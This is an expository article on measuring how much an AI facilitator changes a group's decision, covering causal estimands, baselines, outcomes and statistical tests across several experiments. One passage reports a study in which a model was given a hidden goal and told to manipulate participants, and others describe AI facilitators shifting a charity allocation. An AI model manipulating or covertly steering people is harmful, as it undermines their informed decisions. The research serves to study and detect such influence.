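# Measuring how much an AI system changed a group's decision

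## What it means for an AI to change a group's decision

An AI system's influence on a group decision is the difference between what the group decides with the system taking part and what it would have decided under some other arrangement. A group decision is the single result that a group produces by its rule, such as a vote, a choice among options or a split of a budget. The AI has no vote, but it may write the papers that members read beforehand or act as a facilitator, meaning a person or AI that runs a discussion by prompting, summarizing or keeping order. Researchers measure this influence using logic from statistics and some concepts from political science, and they now run experiments in which they give an AI to some groups and withhold it from others.

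Suppose a city picks 101 residents at random and asks them to vote on a proposal. They read a brief that an AI wrote, discuss it with an AI facilitator present, and vote. The proposal passes 54 to 47. Afterwards, someone on the losing side complains that the AI changed the result.

The complaint could mean several things. Perhaps some members arrived as opponents and left as supporters. Perhaps the proposal would have failed without the AI, since four yes voters switching to no would have been enough to defeat it. Or the complainant may suspect that whoever set up the AI wanted the proposal to pass, or that the AI used tactics no honest chair would use. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence. Only the second is about the decision itself, and it is the hardest to check by watching the assembly, because it depends on what would have happened at a meeting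 without the AI.

### Two possible results, one of them observed

Let *a* stand for the condition the assembly actually had, with the AI's brief and the AI facilitator, and *b* for the baseline, such as a brief by civil servants and no facilitator. D(*a*) and D(*b*) are the decisions the assembly would reach under each condition, which statisticians call potential outcomes. For this assembly, D(*a*) is yes. If D(*b*) is no, the AI condition changed the result from failing to passing. If D(*b*) is also yes, the proposal would have passed anyway.

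We cannot observe D(*b*). The assembly met once, under *a*, and a second meeting without the AI would not reveal it, because the members have already read the brief and heard each other out. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) is the standard reference. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who lives another four years after the standard treatment. Her doctors will never know that she would have lived only one year after new surgery.

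What researchers can estimate is an average over many groups. The effect of *a* relative to *b* is

Effect = Pr[D(*a*) = yes] − Pr[D(*b*) = yes],

where Pr stands for the share of groups, in some stated population of groups, that would decide yes under the condition. If 60 percent of such assemblies would pass the proposal with the AI and 45 percent would pass it under the baseline, the effect is 15 percentage points.

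Researchers can estimate the average difference because it equals the difference between the two average outcomes. Finding the difference for one assembly would require both of its potential outcomes, but each average can be estimated from a separate set of groups, provided the two sets are alike. Random assignment makes them alike apart from chance. Assemblies that would have voted yes in any case end up in both conditions in roughly equal proportions, and chance matters less as the number of groups grows.

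Without random assignment, the comparison can be badly misleading. The lecture notes *A Definition of Causal Effect* give an example in which a treatment has no average effect, because the outcome would occur in half of the people whether everyone or nobody received the treatment. Yet the outcome occurs in 54 percent of those who received it and 43 percent of those who did not. Similarly, cities that choose to use an AI facilitator might already be keener on new proposals than other cities.

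Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, report an experiment that fits the formula closely. They put 414 strangers into 138 groups of three and had each group choose the best of three job candidates by online chat. This was a hidden-profile task, meaning that members could find the best candidate only by sharing facts each held privately. The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to have no facilitator, 46 to an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and 46 to one that wrote to each member privately. The AI summarized, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate, without knowing which candidate was best. A group succeeded if all three members voted for the best candidate. Of the groups without a facilitator, 15 succeeded (32.6 percent), compared with 26 in each AI condition (56.5 percent), so the estimated effect is about 24 percentage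 points. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either form of AI as without it, but with this few groups the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio is wide, running from 1.15, a slight advantage, to 6.28, a very large one.

The 24 points are also a net figure. The AI may have led some groups to the best candidate and others away from it, and the formula subtracts the second share from the first. An AI that turned a tenth of all assemblies from no to yes and another tenth from yes to no would have an effect of zero by this measure, although it had reversed a fifth of the decisions. The average also doesn't show which of the 26 successful groups succeeded because of the AI. A claim about a particular assembly requires further assumptions or other methods.

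### Dahl's definition of power

The idea behind the formula goes back at least to 1957, when the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. The drivers would have done so anyway, and most people would think him mentally ill for claiming power over them. But if a policeman stands at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead and orders it to turn, he has power over the drivers who turn.

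Dahl measured A's power over B as a difference in probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B takes a given action if A acts and p₂ is the probability if A does not. For example, if the probability that the Senate votes for higher taxes is 0.4 with a television appeal from the president and 0.1 without one, then M is 0.3. If A is the AI and B is the assembly, M is the effect defined above, and the baseline is the AI doing nothing.

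M does not depend on what A intends, and it can be negative. Dahl's example is a father whose requests to stay home and mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming. Agreement with the outcome is also no sign of influence, which is more important for anyone reading a meeting transcript. Dahl described a senator, the "chameleon", who takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. A ranking based on recorded votes would put this senator among the most powerful, even though the senator influenced nobody. An AI facilitator may be a chameleon too if it announces that the assembly seems to be leaning towards yes shortly before the assembly votes yes, but the transcript would look the same if the announcement had changed the result.

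Dahl's definition doesn't specify what "otherwise" means. In the policeman example, there is little doubt that the cars would go straight on if the officer gave no order. The Senate case was harder because roll calls record votes for and against a bill but never a senator doing nothing. Dahl and two co-workers therefore compared how often bills passed when a senator supported them with how often they passed when the same senator opposed them. This is a reasonable measure, but its baseline is opposition rather than the inaction in the definition.

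The choice of comparison is even wider for an AI facilitator. Without the AI, the assembly might have no facilitator, a human one, or an AI with different instructions. Each alternative gives its own D(*b*), and the same AI could have a large effect relative to one and none relative to another. The Oxford lecture notes *Causal Effects* make the general point that people speak of "the" causal effect, but many quantities could have that name, typically comparisons between two settings of a treatment. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty with recommender systems, which select what people see in a feed. The absence of a recommender could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

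Córdova and colleagues chose no facilitation as their baseline because most groups meet without a facilitator. That is a sound choice for estimating what such groups would gain, but the 24 points don't show whether a trained human would have done as well. A complete claim about influence must name the outcome, both conditions and the population of groups. Statisticians call a quantity specified this way an estimand. Naming the baseline gives other people something definite to check, but it doesn't make the baseline neutral, since a human facilitator or an unmoderated discussion also influences what a group decides.

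### Why before-and-after change is not an effect

An AI's effect on an assembly's vote is the difference between the actual vote and the vote the members would have cast without the AI. Comparing the final vote with a poll taken on the first morning doesn't measure this, because the members would have talked to one another, read the news and thought more about the question anyway. Suppose 46 members favoured the proposal at the start and 54 voted for it at the end. Support rose by eight, but some or all of that change might have happened without the AI. The table gives three invented possibilities for how the members would have voted without it, all consistent with the same poll and final vote.

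| Yes votes the baseline would have produced | Yes votes with the AI | Change since the first poll | Effect on yes votes | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 54 | +8 | +1 | None: it passes either way |
| 48 | 54 | +8 | +6 | It passes instead of failing |
| 60 | 54 | +8 | −6 | None: it passes by less |

In the case with a baseline of 60, support rose, but less than it would have without the AI, so the before-and-after comparison gets even the direction of the AI's effect wrong. Likewise, when polls show no change, the AI may still have had an effect by keeping people from changing their views.

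The hiring experiment shows how large the error can be. Each member's information sheet pointed to a different candidate, so a group whose members followed their sheets would have started with no unanimous choice. Groups without an AI reached 32.6 percent success just by talking, and groups with an AI reached 56.5 percent. Someone who looked only at the groups with an AI would see success rise from roughly zero and might credit the AI with the whole gain, even though more than half of it would have come anyway.

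Carroll and colleagues also object to using the starting point as a baseline because people's preferences change without anyone manipulating them, and many of these changes are welcome, as when a news feed keeps a reader informed. They are responding to researchers who have counted any significant change in a person's preferences as manipulation. They point instead to attempts to estimate "natural shifts", the changes a person would undergo without the system. The direct way to estimate natural shifts for groups is to run comparable groups under the baseline condition.

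### Opinion, decision, intention and manipulation

A group's decision depends on its voting rule as well as its members' opinions, so an AI can change the opinions without changing the decision. If it raised support in the assembly from 55 votes to 75, the proposal would have passed anyway. In an assembly that would otherwise have split 50 to 51, changing a single vote is enough to change the outcome.

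Experiments have found similar gaps between a group's discussion and its decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator increased the amount of information that members shared, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final choice. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but one version of the facilitator lowered the share going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and the shift carried through to the actual payout. Measuring only consensus would have missed this effect.

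An AI steers a group when it has a directional effect on what the group decides, whether or not anyone intended it. The effect formula has no term for intention. An AI with scrupulously even-handed instructions might still swing the vote because its summaries put one side's case more fluently, and an official's instruction to favour the proposal might have no effect. It is not obvious what it would mean for the AI itself to intend something. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, and they find no consensus on how to test for that. They distinguish intent from incentive, which exists when influencing people would raise the system's reward during training, even if the system never acts on it.

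An effect also does not show that the influence was wrongful. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can weigh, while manipulation circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On their account, manipulation is harmful as a process even when it fails, and its outcome may or may not cause further harm.

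Their experiments, with 10,101 individual participants, measured the process and the outcome separately. In one condition, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not. Both versions changed participants' beliefs more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On some measures in finance and health, the version told to manipulate did better. Still, a count of manipulative cues is a poor substitute for a measured effect. The control cards also argued for one side, so these effects are relative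 to another source of persuasion.

The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes influence from wrongful influence. Article 5 covers AI systems that cause a person or group to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which is close to Dahl's wording. It prohibits these systems only if they also use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision, and if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to distort behaviour, but it requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, and it does not cover lawful persuasion. Proof that the AI changed the assembly's vote from no to yes would therefore bear on one condition of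 the prohibition, and the others would still have to be established.

If the AI affected the assembly, it could have done so through framing, information selection or timing. Framing is how the brief and the facilitator word things, such as whether they give a cost as a total for the city or a sum per household. Information selection is the choice of which facts and arguments reach the members. Timing is when the AI intervenes. A summary given while members are still arguing may have a different effect from the same summary given just before the vote.

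## Choosing the outcome: opinions, agreement or the decision itself

A researcher measuring an AI's effect on a group could record the group's vote, the members' opinions before and after the meeting, how far apart those opinions end up, how many facts the members share, or how satisfied they are. An AI can change one of these without changing the others, so whether it appears to have had any influence can depend on which one the researcher records. In the charity experiment, for example, the allocation of money changed, but agreement did not change significantly. In the hiring experiment of Córdova and colleagues, most of the 24-point rise in correct decisions reflects groups agreeing more often.

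### What each outcome leaves out

Opinions are easy to survey, but the result depends on when the researcher asks and how the answers are combined. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to examine their own views, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. Just before the discussion, participants had moved an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot condition and 0.24 in the video condition. But by the end of the discussion, they had moved 0.73 points in the chatbot condition, 0.76 in the writing condition and 0.79 in the video condition.

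Li and colleagues conclude from the similar totals that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, but the totals are weak evidence because they ignore direction. The totals would match even if everyone in one condition had moved towards a policy and everyone in another had moved equally far away from it. Li and colleagues also report that the direction of change did not differ between conditions. This is better evidence, although failing to find a difference doesn't show that the difference is small. The groups took no vote, so there was no decision for the chatbot to change.

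The spread of opinions has a similar limitation. In the same experiment, the gap between the most extreme members of a group narrowed during discussion by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Each narrowing is significant on its own, but that doesn't establish that the chatbot groups converged more than the others. A narrower gap also doesn't show which position the group converged on.

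Researchers can also ask whether members approve of a text. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts a statement for a group to endorse and revises it after members criticize it. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), members approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many members held them, while the revisions tended to give minority views more weight than that. Researchers who measured only approval would have seen the improvement but not the added weight given to minority views.

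Counting the facts that members share can show that a discussion was better informed, but members may not use what they learn. In Alsobay's city-choice experiment, the AI increased the number of facts shared but did not improve the choice.

The definition of influence refers to the decision itself, but a decision carries little information. Votes of 54 to 47 and 96 to 5 both count as a yes, and each assembly produces only one result, so a study needs many assemblies to detect a difference. Recording the margin as well recovers some of the lost information.

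### The charity experiment

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers two studies with 879 participants in groups of three. Each group discussed nine charities by text chat, three in each of three rounds. In each round, members privately divided a budget among the three charities, talked for five minutes, and privately divided the budget again. The average of their final splits was the group's allocation. The researchers paid out $7,200 based on these allocations and told participants that groups with more agreement would have more weight in the payout.

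The first study, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, had three rounds in random order, two with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitator and one with no facilitator. In one round, Gemini summarized the discussion and pointed out common ground. In another, it used a set of principles to spot six problems, such as agreement without reasons or a member who stayed quiet, and spoke up when it noticed one. Both versions had instructions to be neutral, and the summarizing version also had instructions not to suggest allocations.

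The main outcome was the change in agreement between the first and second splits. Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o is the average squared difference between two members' shares for the same charity, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two of the nine shares in the round, whichever charity they belong to. With three people and three charities, α runs from −1/3 to 1. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 100:

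Score = (300α + 100) / 4.

This simplifies to the percentage of the variation among the nine shares that lies between charities and not between members.

One group in the second study started with splits of 60/20/20, 45/30/25 and 40/30/30 between the Global Fund for Women, an ocean charity and a rainforest charity. Those splits score about 75. The group would have scored 100 if all three members had then settled on 60/20/20, but also if they had settled on 20/40/40, which gives the women's charity a third as much. An AI could therefore redirect any amount of money without affecting the score, provided that the members moved together. Near an even split, the score can also be 0 when members almost agree, as with 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34.

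The table gives the main results of the second study.

| Outcome | No facilitator | Summarizing AI | Principles-based AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in agreement score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, relative to no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Satisfaction with the outcome, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
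| Messages from members per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The differences in agreement were not statistically significant. The median score after an unfacilitated discussion was already 100, perhaps partly because the payout rewarded agreement, so there was little room for improvement. But both facilitators lowered the Global Fund for Women's share. If all groups had counted equally in the payout, the two shifts would have cost the charity roughly $65 of the $6,281 paid out in the second study, a small sum, though the same percentage of a city budget would be large.

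When asked at the end to compare the three rounds, participants preferred having a facilitator, and many of those who preferred an AI said it had included everyone. Yet the ratings participants gave after each round were almost the same with and without the AI, members wrote slightly fewer messages when it was present, and the imbalance in who spoke barely changed. The result for satisfaction in this study therefore depends on whether people rate a meeting on its own or rank it against others. Parisi and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain some of the preference.

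### How strong the evidence of steering is

Parisi and colleagues label the charity-by-charity analysis exploratory. They chose their sample size to detect changes in agreement, and none of their research questions was specifically about the Global Fund for Women. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a shift. If neither facilitator had any effect, 18 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about 60 percent of the time.

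The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0028. The reported p-values for the Global Fund for Women are below 0.001, so they pass, and they would still pass if the count included the three models in the first study, for 45 tests in all. The number of charities is therefore not enough to dismiss the finding.

A more serious problem is that neither the paper nor its appendices state whether the statistical test compared people or groups. The researchers used Welch's two-sided t-test, which compares two averages. Each group saw the Global Fund for Women in only one round, so there were about 75 groups per condition, or 225 people. By the end of a discussion, group members often gave identical splits, and three identical splits carry no more information than one. If the test treated them as independent, it could have understated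 the standard error by a factor of up to 1.7. Correcting for the full factor would raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06. The result could remain significant if the actual p-value is far below 0.001, but the paper gives only the threshold.

Both comparisons use the same unfacilitated groups, so the fall under both facilitators is not an independent replication. If those groups happened to like the women's charity more than most, its share would seem to fall under both facilitators. The first splits can be used to check for this. Members made them before the facilitator had spoken in that round, so a test should find no difference between conditions. The reported shifts compare only final splits and do not adjust for where members began.

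Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini raised the International Fund for Animal Welfare's share in the first study. But every round of that study had an AI facilitator, so the human-only baseline must have come from the second study. The difference could therefore reflect differences between the two studies' participants as well as any effect of the AI. This makes the comparison much weaker than the one for the Global Fund for Women, where groups were randomly assigned to have a facilitator or not.

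The proposed mechanism is that the AI repeated members' suggestions, which gave unusual ones more prominence. One transcript from the first study illustrates this. A member had split the money 40/40/20 between two animal charities and one for orphans, and another had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change. The AI restated both splits and noted that the second might leave the orphans' charity with nothing. The first member then offered to go up to 50/50. The AI proposed 50/50/0 to the group, asked the members one by one to confirm it, and declared a consensus.

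A single transcript can't show that the group would have decided differently on its own, and the broader evidence that the AI amplified outliers is thin. Shifts were larger for charities on which unfacilitated participants varied more, as the researchers would expect if the AI was amplifying outliers. But chance would produce the same pattern, since averages of more variable numbers differ more from one sample to the next. The summarizing AI, whose main job was to restate what people had said, also shifted the women's charity's share less than the principles-based AI did. And amplifying outliers doesn't explain why that share fell, since an unusually high proposal would be just as easy to repeat as an unusually low one.

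It is therefore still uncertain whether the facilitators lowered the Global Fund for Women's share, but a new experiment designed specifically to test this could settle the question.

### Correct decisions or unanimous ones

The hiring experiment avoided part of this difficulty because it had a right answer. The three members of each group compared three candidates on ten attributes. All of them saw four of the attributes, and each saw two more that the others did not. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. After chatting for at least five minutes, the members voted separately, and each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for the best candidate.

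Córdova and colleagues designed their AI to speak only when it seemed useful. The system checked the chat every ten seconds, and if there was a new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help. A summary scored higher when members were discussing several attributes at once or asking what they had covered. A nudge scored higher when someone had been silent for eight to ten messages. A devil's-advocate message, which argued for a rival candidate, scored higher when members agreed quickly without objections. An intervention scored lower if the AI had recently made one of the same kind.

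If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If someone had posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and scored the conversation again. Almost every participant in the AI conditions saw a summary. Fewer saw a nudge: 22 percent when the AI wrote privately and 59 percent when it wrote to the whole group. The prompt for the AI that wrote to the group listed which attributes each member held privately, though not the ratings. This gave it an advantage few human chairs would have, because it could ask each member about the attributes that member held.

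Success required three correct votes, so a group could fail by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by not agreeing. Córdova and colleagues report the effect on unanimity separately, with odds ratios of 4.11 for the private AI and 4.75 for the group AI. Those ratios imply the following counts, out of 46 groups in each condition.

| Result of the vote | No facilitator | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
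| All three chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Half of the groups without an AI reached unanimity, compared with 82 percent of the groups with one. Among unanimous groups, the choice was correct 65 percent of the time without an AI and 69 percent of the time with one. If that accuracy had stayed at 65 percent, the rise in unanimity alone would have raised the success rate from 32.6 to 53.2 percent, about 21 points of the 24-point increase. The AI conditions also had slightly more groups that were unanimously wrong, which is a little surprising because the AI facilitator was instructed to challenge early agreement.

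This breakdown is arithmetic and doesn't isolate two causal effects. The groups that agreed only because of the AI may have been those that found the task hardest. If so, keeping accuracy at 69 percent among so many more unanimous groups would itself be an achievement.

The evidence on information is mixed. Groups without an AI mentioned an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 under the private AI and 2.3 under the group AI. Only the increase under the group AI was significant. According to an appendix, all three members had seen enough by the end of the chat to identify the best candidate in 15 groups without an AI, 12 with the private AI and 19 with the group AI. Compared with the groups without an AI, those with the private AI thus included three fewer fully informed groups but had 11 more successes. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private AI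 helped groups turn limited knowledge into a unanimous vote. The figures fit that explanation, but there are too few groups in each category to confirm it.

For a committee that must be unanimous to act, the 24 points are the relevant figure. Most assemblies decide by majority, and the paper doesn't report how many groups had a majority for the best candidate. Its counts are consistent with anything from a 26-point drop in the success rate to a 43-point rise. The AI would have caused the drop if every divided group without an AI had such a majority and no divided group with the private AI did, and the rise in the opposite case. If half of the divided groups in every condition had a majority for the best candidate, the gain would be about 8 points. A researcher with the individual votes could calculate the actual change in minutes.

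### Fixing the outcome in advance

When a study records ten outcomes, one will often appear to support what the researchers hoped to find. Preregistration limits this. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated plan that names the main outcome, the comparison, the rules for excluding groups and the statistical test. They can still report other results, but readers can tell which ones they planned to test. Alsobay preregistered the number of facts shared as the primary outcome and labelled the analysis of decisions exploratory. That is honest reporting, but the AI succeeded on the registered outcome without showing a benefit to the decision.

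For a claim about influence on a decision, the primary outcome should be the result under the rule that the group would really use. The plan should say what counts as a majority or a tie, and what happens if someone doesn't vote. Missing votes can affect many groups. Córdova and colleagues excluded 42 groups under a preregistered rule because at least one member never cast a final vote. Other outcomes, such as opinions and facts shared, are still worth recording because they may help explain the result.

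If there are several main tests, the plan should also include a correction for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction is strict. A common alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. If a larger p-value has a lower adjusted value than a smaller one, the smaller one takes that adjusted value too. Li and colleagues used this procedure for three comparisons of discussion quality. Their second-smallest p-value, 0.026, became 0.026 × 3/2 = 0.039 and remained significant.

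Researchers should test for steering in both directions, because a one-sided test can detect a shift only in the predicted direction. A one-sided test may be acceptable when the hypothesis is that an AI will help people share facts, as in the tests by Córdova and colleagues, but it isn't acceptable for a budget, where nobody may have predicted which item's share would fall. The researcher has to examine every budget item, because the shares add up to 100 percent and the gains and losses cancel exactly in an average.

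A permutation test can do this for all the items at once. In the charity study, the researcher would divide each of the 18 shifts by its standard error and note the largest in either direction. They would then randomly reassign the three conditions among each group's rounds, recalculate the 18 shifts in the same way and note the largest again. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the proportion of reassignments whose largest shift was at least as large as the real one. This method accounts for the number of charities and for the fact that one charity's loss is another's gain. It also keeps each group intact, so three members who agree don't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

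The plan should also state the smallest shift that would matter, which is four votes in the assembly that voted 54 to 47. A study that finds no significant effect, but whose confidence interval includes a shift of ten votes, has not shown that the AI is harmless there. To support a claim of no steering, the interval must exclude shifts of four or more votes in either direction.

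## Choosing the comparison: no AI, a human facilitator or a differently instructed AI

In the hiring experiment of Córdova and colleagues, an AI that wrote to the whole group had an effect of 24 percentage points on how well groups did compared with no facilitator, and zero compared with an AI that wrote to each member privately. A committee that currently meets without a facilitator needs the first figure, while one that has already decided to use an AI and is choosing between these two versions needs the second.

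The most useful baseline is usually whatever the group would have had without the AI. But it may be expensive to run, and it may differ from the AI condition in several ways, so a researcher can't tell which difference produced the effect.

### One AI and three baselines

Alsobay and three colleagues at Microsoft Research compared an AI facilitator with three alternatives in their experiment on choosing a city for a sporting event. Each of the 281 five-person groups spent ten minutes choosing between three invented cities by text chat. With each positive fact counted as +1 and each negative fact as −1, the full set of 30 facts gave Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers divided the facts so that Myloria scored highest on every member's sheet, which made this a hidden-profile task.

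They randomly assigned 70 groups to have no facilitator. Another 71 saw a single written message before the discussion, saying that people might have different information and asking them to encourage everyone to share it. In 70 groups, a sixth participant with no special training acted as facilitator, and in the remaining 70, OpenAI's GPT-4o did. The human and the AI had the same core instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities. The AI wrote every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

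Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator, 1.58 more than groups that saw the message and 2.47 more than groups with a human facilitator. All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The results for the final choice were much less clear. The table gives the number of groups in which a majority chose Eldoron, calculated from the published percentages, and the AI's estimated effect relative to each baseline.

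| Condition | Groups choosing the best city | Effect of the AI relative to this baseline | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 22 of 70 (31%) | −8.6 points | −23 to +6 |
| One-time message | 15 of 71 (21%) | +1.7 points | −12 to +15 |
| Human facilitator | 21 of 70 (30%) | −7.1 points | −22 to +7 |
| AI facilitator | 16 of 70 (23%) | – | – |

For the comparison with no facilitator, the standard error is

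√(0.314 × 0.686 / 70 + 0.229 × 0.771 / 70) = 0.075,

and the interval is −0.086 ± 1.96 × 0.075. (Subtracting the rounded percentages gives −8 points instead of −8.6.) The data are therefore compatible with an AI that costs groups 23 points and with one that gains them 6.

Neither the −8.6 nor the +1.7 is good evidence for or against the AI, because all three intervals include zero and a test of all four conditions together found no significant difference (p = 0.42). The two estimates differ by 10.3 points, which is the gap between the groups without a facilitator and the groups that saw the message. It is hard to believe that one sentence asking people to share information made groups do ten points worse, so much of that gap is probably chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 points, the researchers would have needed about 420 groups per condition. They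 had a sixth of that number, because they chose their sample size to detect a difference of two facts.

The ranking of the baselines also depends on which outcome is measured. If every group had added up the scores of the facts its members mentioned, Eldoron would have won in 63 percent of groups with the AI, 60 percent without a facilitator, 48 percent with the message and 47 percent with a human. On this measure, the AI's estimated effect is +3, +15 or +16 percentage points, depending on the baseline, although these differences aren't significant either.

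### No facilitator, or a written message

Running groups without a facilitator is easy, and it shows what a group would gain or lose by adding the AI to an ordinary meeting. It doesn't show which aspect of the AI's involvement made the difference. In the city experiment, the AI sent about seven messages averaging 79 words, so members had over 500 extra words to read in ten minutes. Some participants said they felt rushed, and the researchers suggest that the long messages may have crowded out members' own. If the AI did lower the share of groups choosing Eldoron, the extra reading could be the reason, and shorter messages might fix the problem.

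A baseline with no AI and no facilitator is misleading when the meeting would otherwise have had a human facilitator. An AI that improves on an unmoderated chat could still be worse than the person it replaces.

A written message is nearly as easy to add as a comparison, and it tests whether a group needs a live facilitator or just a reminder. Groups that saw the message mentioned 1.32 more facts than groups without a facilitator. This is nearly half of the AI's gain of 2.9, although the message's effect was not statistically significant. A buyer who knew only the 2.9 figure might pay for an AI when a reminder on the agenda could provide part of the gain.

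A researcher can make the AI look better by comparing it with a weak message. The message in the city experiment appeared once and faded as the discussion began, while the AI returned every 90 seconds. A more demanding message might have asked each member to list their facts in turn before anyone named a favourite. The comparison is fairest when the message is one a competent organizer would write, and a paper should print it in full.

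### Unassisted reflection and other ways to fill the time

When people use an AI before a meeting, they also spend time thinking about the topic. Besides the chatbot and the unrelated video, the experiment by Li and colleagues had a condition in which people answered similar questions in writing. This condition is an active control, a baseline that includes part of the treatment (here, thinking about the topic) but leaves out the part being tested.

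Before the group discussion, 30.1 percent of participants who used the chatbot had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0 percent of those who did the writing task and 17.4 percent of those who watched the video. The chatbot's effect is 12.7 percentage points relative to the video but 7.1 relative to writing. Without the writing condition, the researchers would have attributed all 12.7 points to the AI, even though people who answered similar questions on their own showed a little under half of that increase.

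The active control leads to the opposite conclusion for the quality of the later discussion. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those after the video and 0.27 higher than those after writing, and writing produced no detectable improvement. This suggests that the interactive questioning helped where solitary reflection did not. Li and colleagues used the same AI model to run the chatbot and score the transcripts, which is not ideal, but they checked the scores against another model and human coders.

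An active control has effects of its own, however. Participants rated their understanding of the policy 0.19 standard deviations higher after the chatbot than after writing, but there was almost no difference between the chatbot and the video. Comparing the chatbot only with writing could therefore make it look as if the AI had improved people's understanding. Writing lowered people's ratings by 0.20 compared with the video, perhaps because it made them notice what they couldn't explain. If so, the lower ratings may have been more accurate. Writing also left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

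Viewers of the video had no contact with an AI, so a difference between the conditions could come from the novelty of chatting with one rather than from what it said about the policy. To rule this out, a researcher could instead have the comparison group talk to the same chatbot for seven minutes about an unrelated topic, such as cooking. This costs about as much as the AI condition, and any effect that the two conversations share can't be detected by comparing them. For example, if talking to a polite chatbot about anything makes people more agreeable in the meeting that follows, the change will appear in both conditions.

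Having the comparison facilitator discuss an unrelated topic is practical only before a meeting. A facilitator that brought up cooking while members were arguing about a budget would be a nuisance, and the AI being tested could easily seem helpful by comparison.

### Which human facilitator?

A human facilitator is the right baseline for an organizer who would otherwise use one, but the result then depends on who the humans are. In the city experiment, the human facilitators sent an average of nine messages of nine words each. They addressed a particular member in 25 percent of their messages, compared with 68 percent for the AI, and almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did so. A trained facilitator would probably have done it more, because drawing out quiet members is a basic part of the job. The AI's advantage of 2.47 facts is over an untrained stranger with brief instructions,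 which is still a relevant comparison for the many committees in which an ordinary member takes the chair.

The researchers also excluded 15 groups with a human facilitator, compared with seven in each other condition. Reasons for exclusion included someone never writing a message or not finishing. Groups with a human facilitator had six people instead of five, so they were more likely to include someone who dropped out, but at the rate in the other conditions, the extra person would raise the expected number of exclusions only to about nine. The rest of the gap may be chance. But if some of the excluded groups had a facilitator who gave up, the remaining facilitators were better than typical volunteers, and the comparison makes the AI look slightly worse than it should.

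Professional facilitators are expensive. Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 American facilitators in an online directory and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. One facilitator could run dozens of ten-minute groups for a few thousand dollars, but the experiment would then compare the AI with only that person. Hiring 20 for a day would cost $30,000 to $60,000 at these rates.

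Research on human facilitators suggests hiring more than one for the comparison. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe that assigned discussion leaders to meetings at random. On many questions, differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in the meetings' answers.

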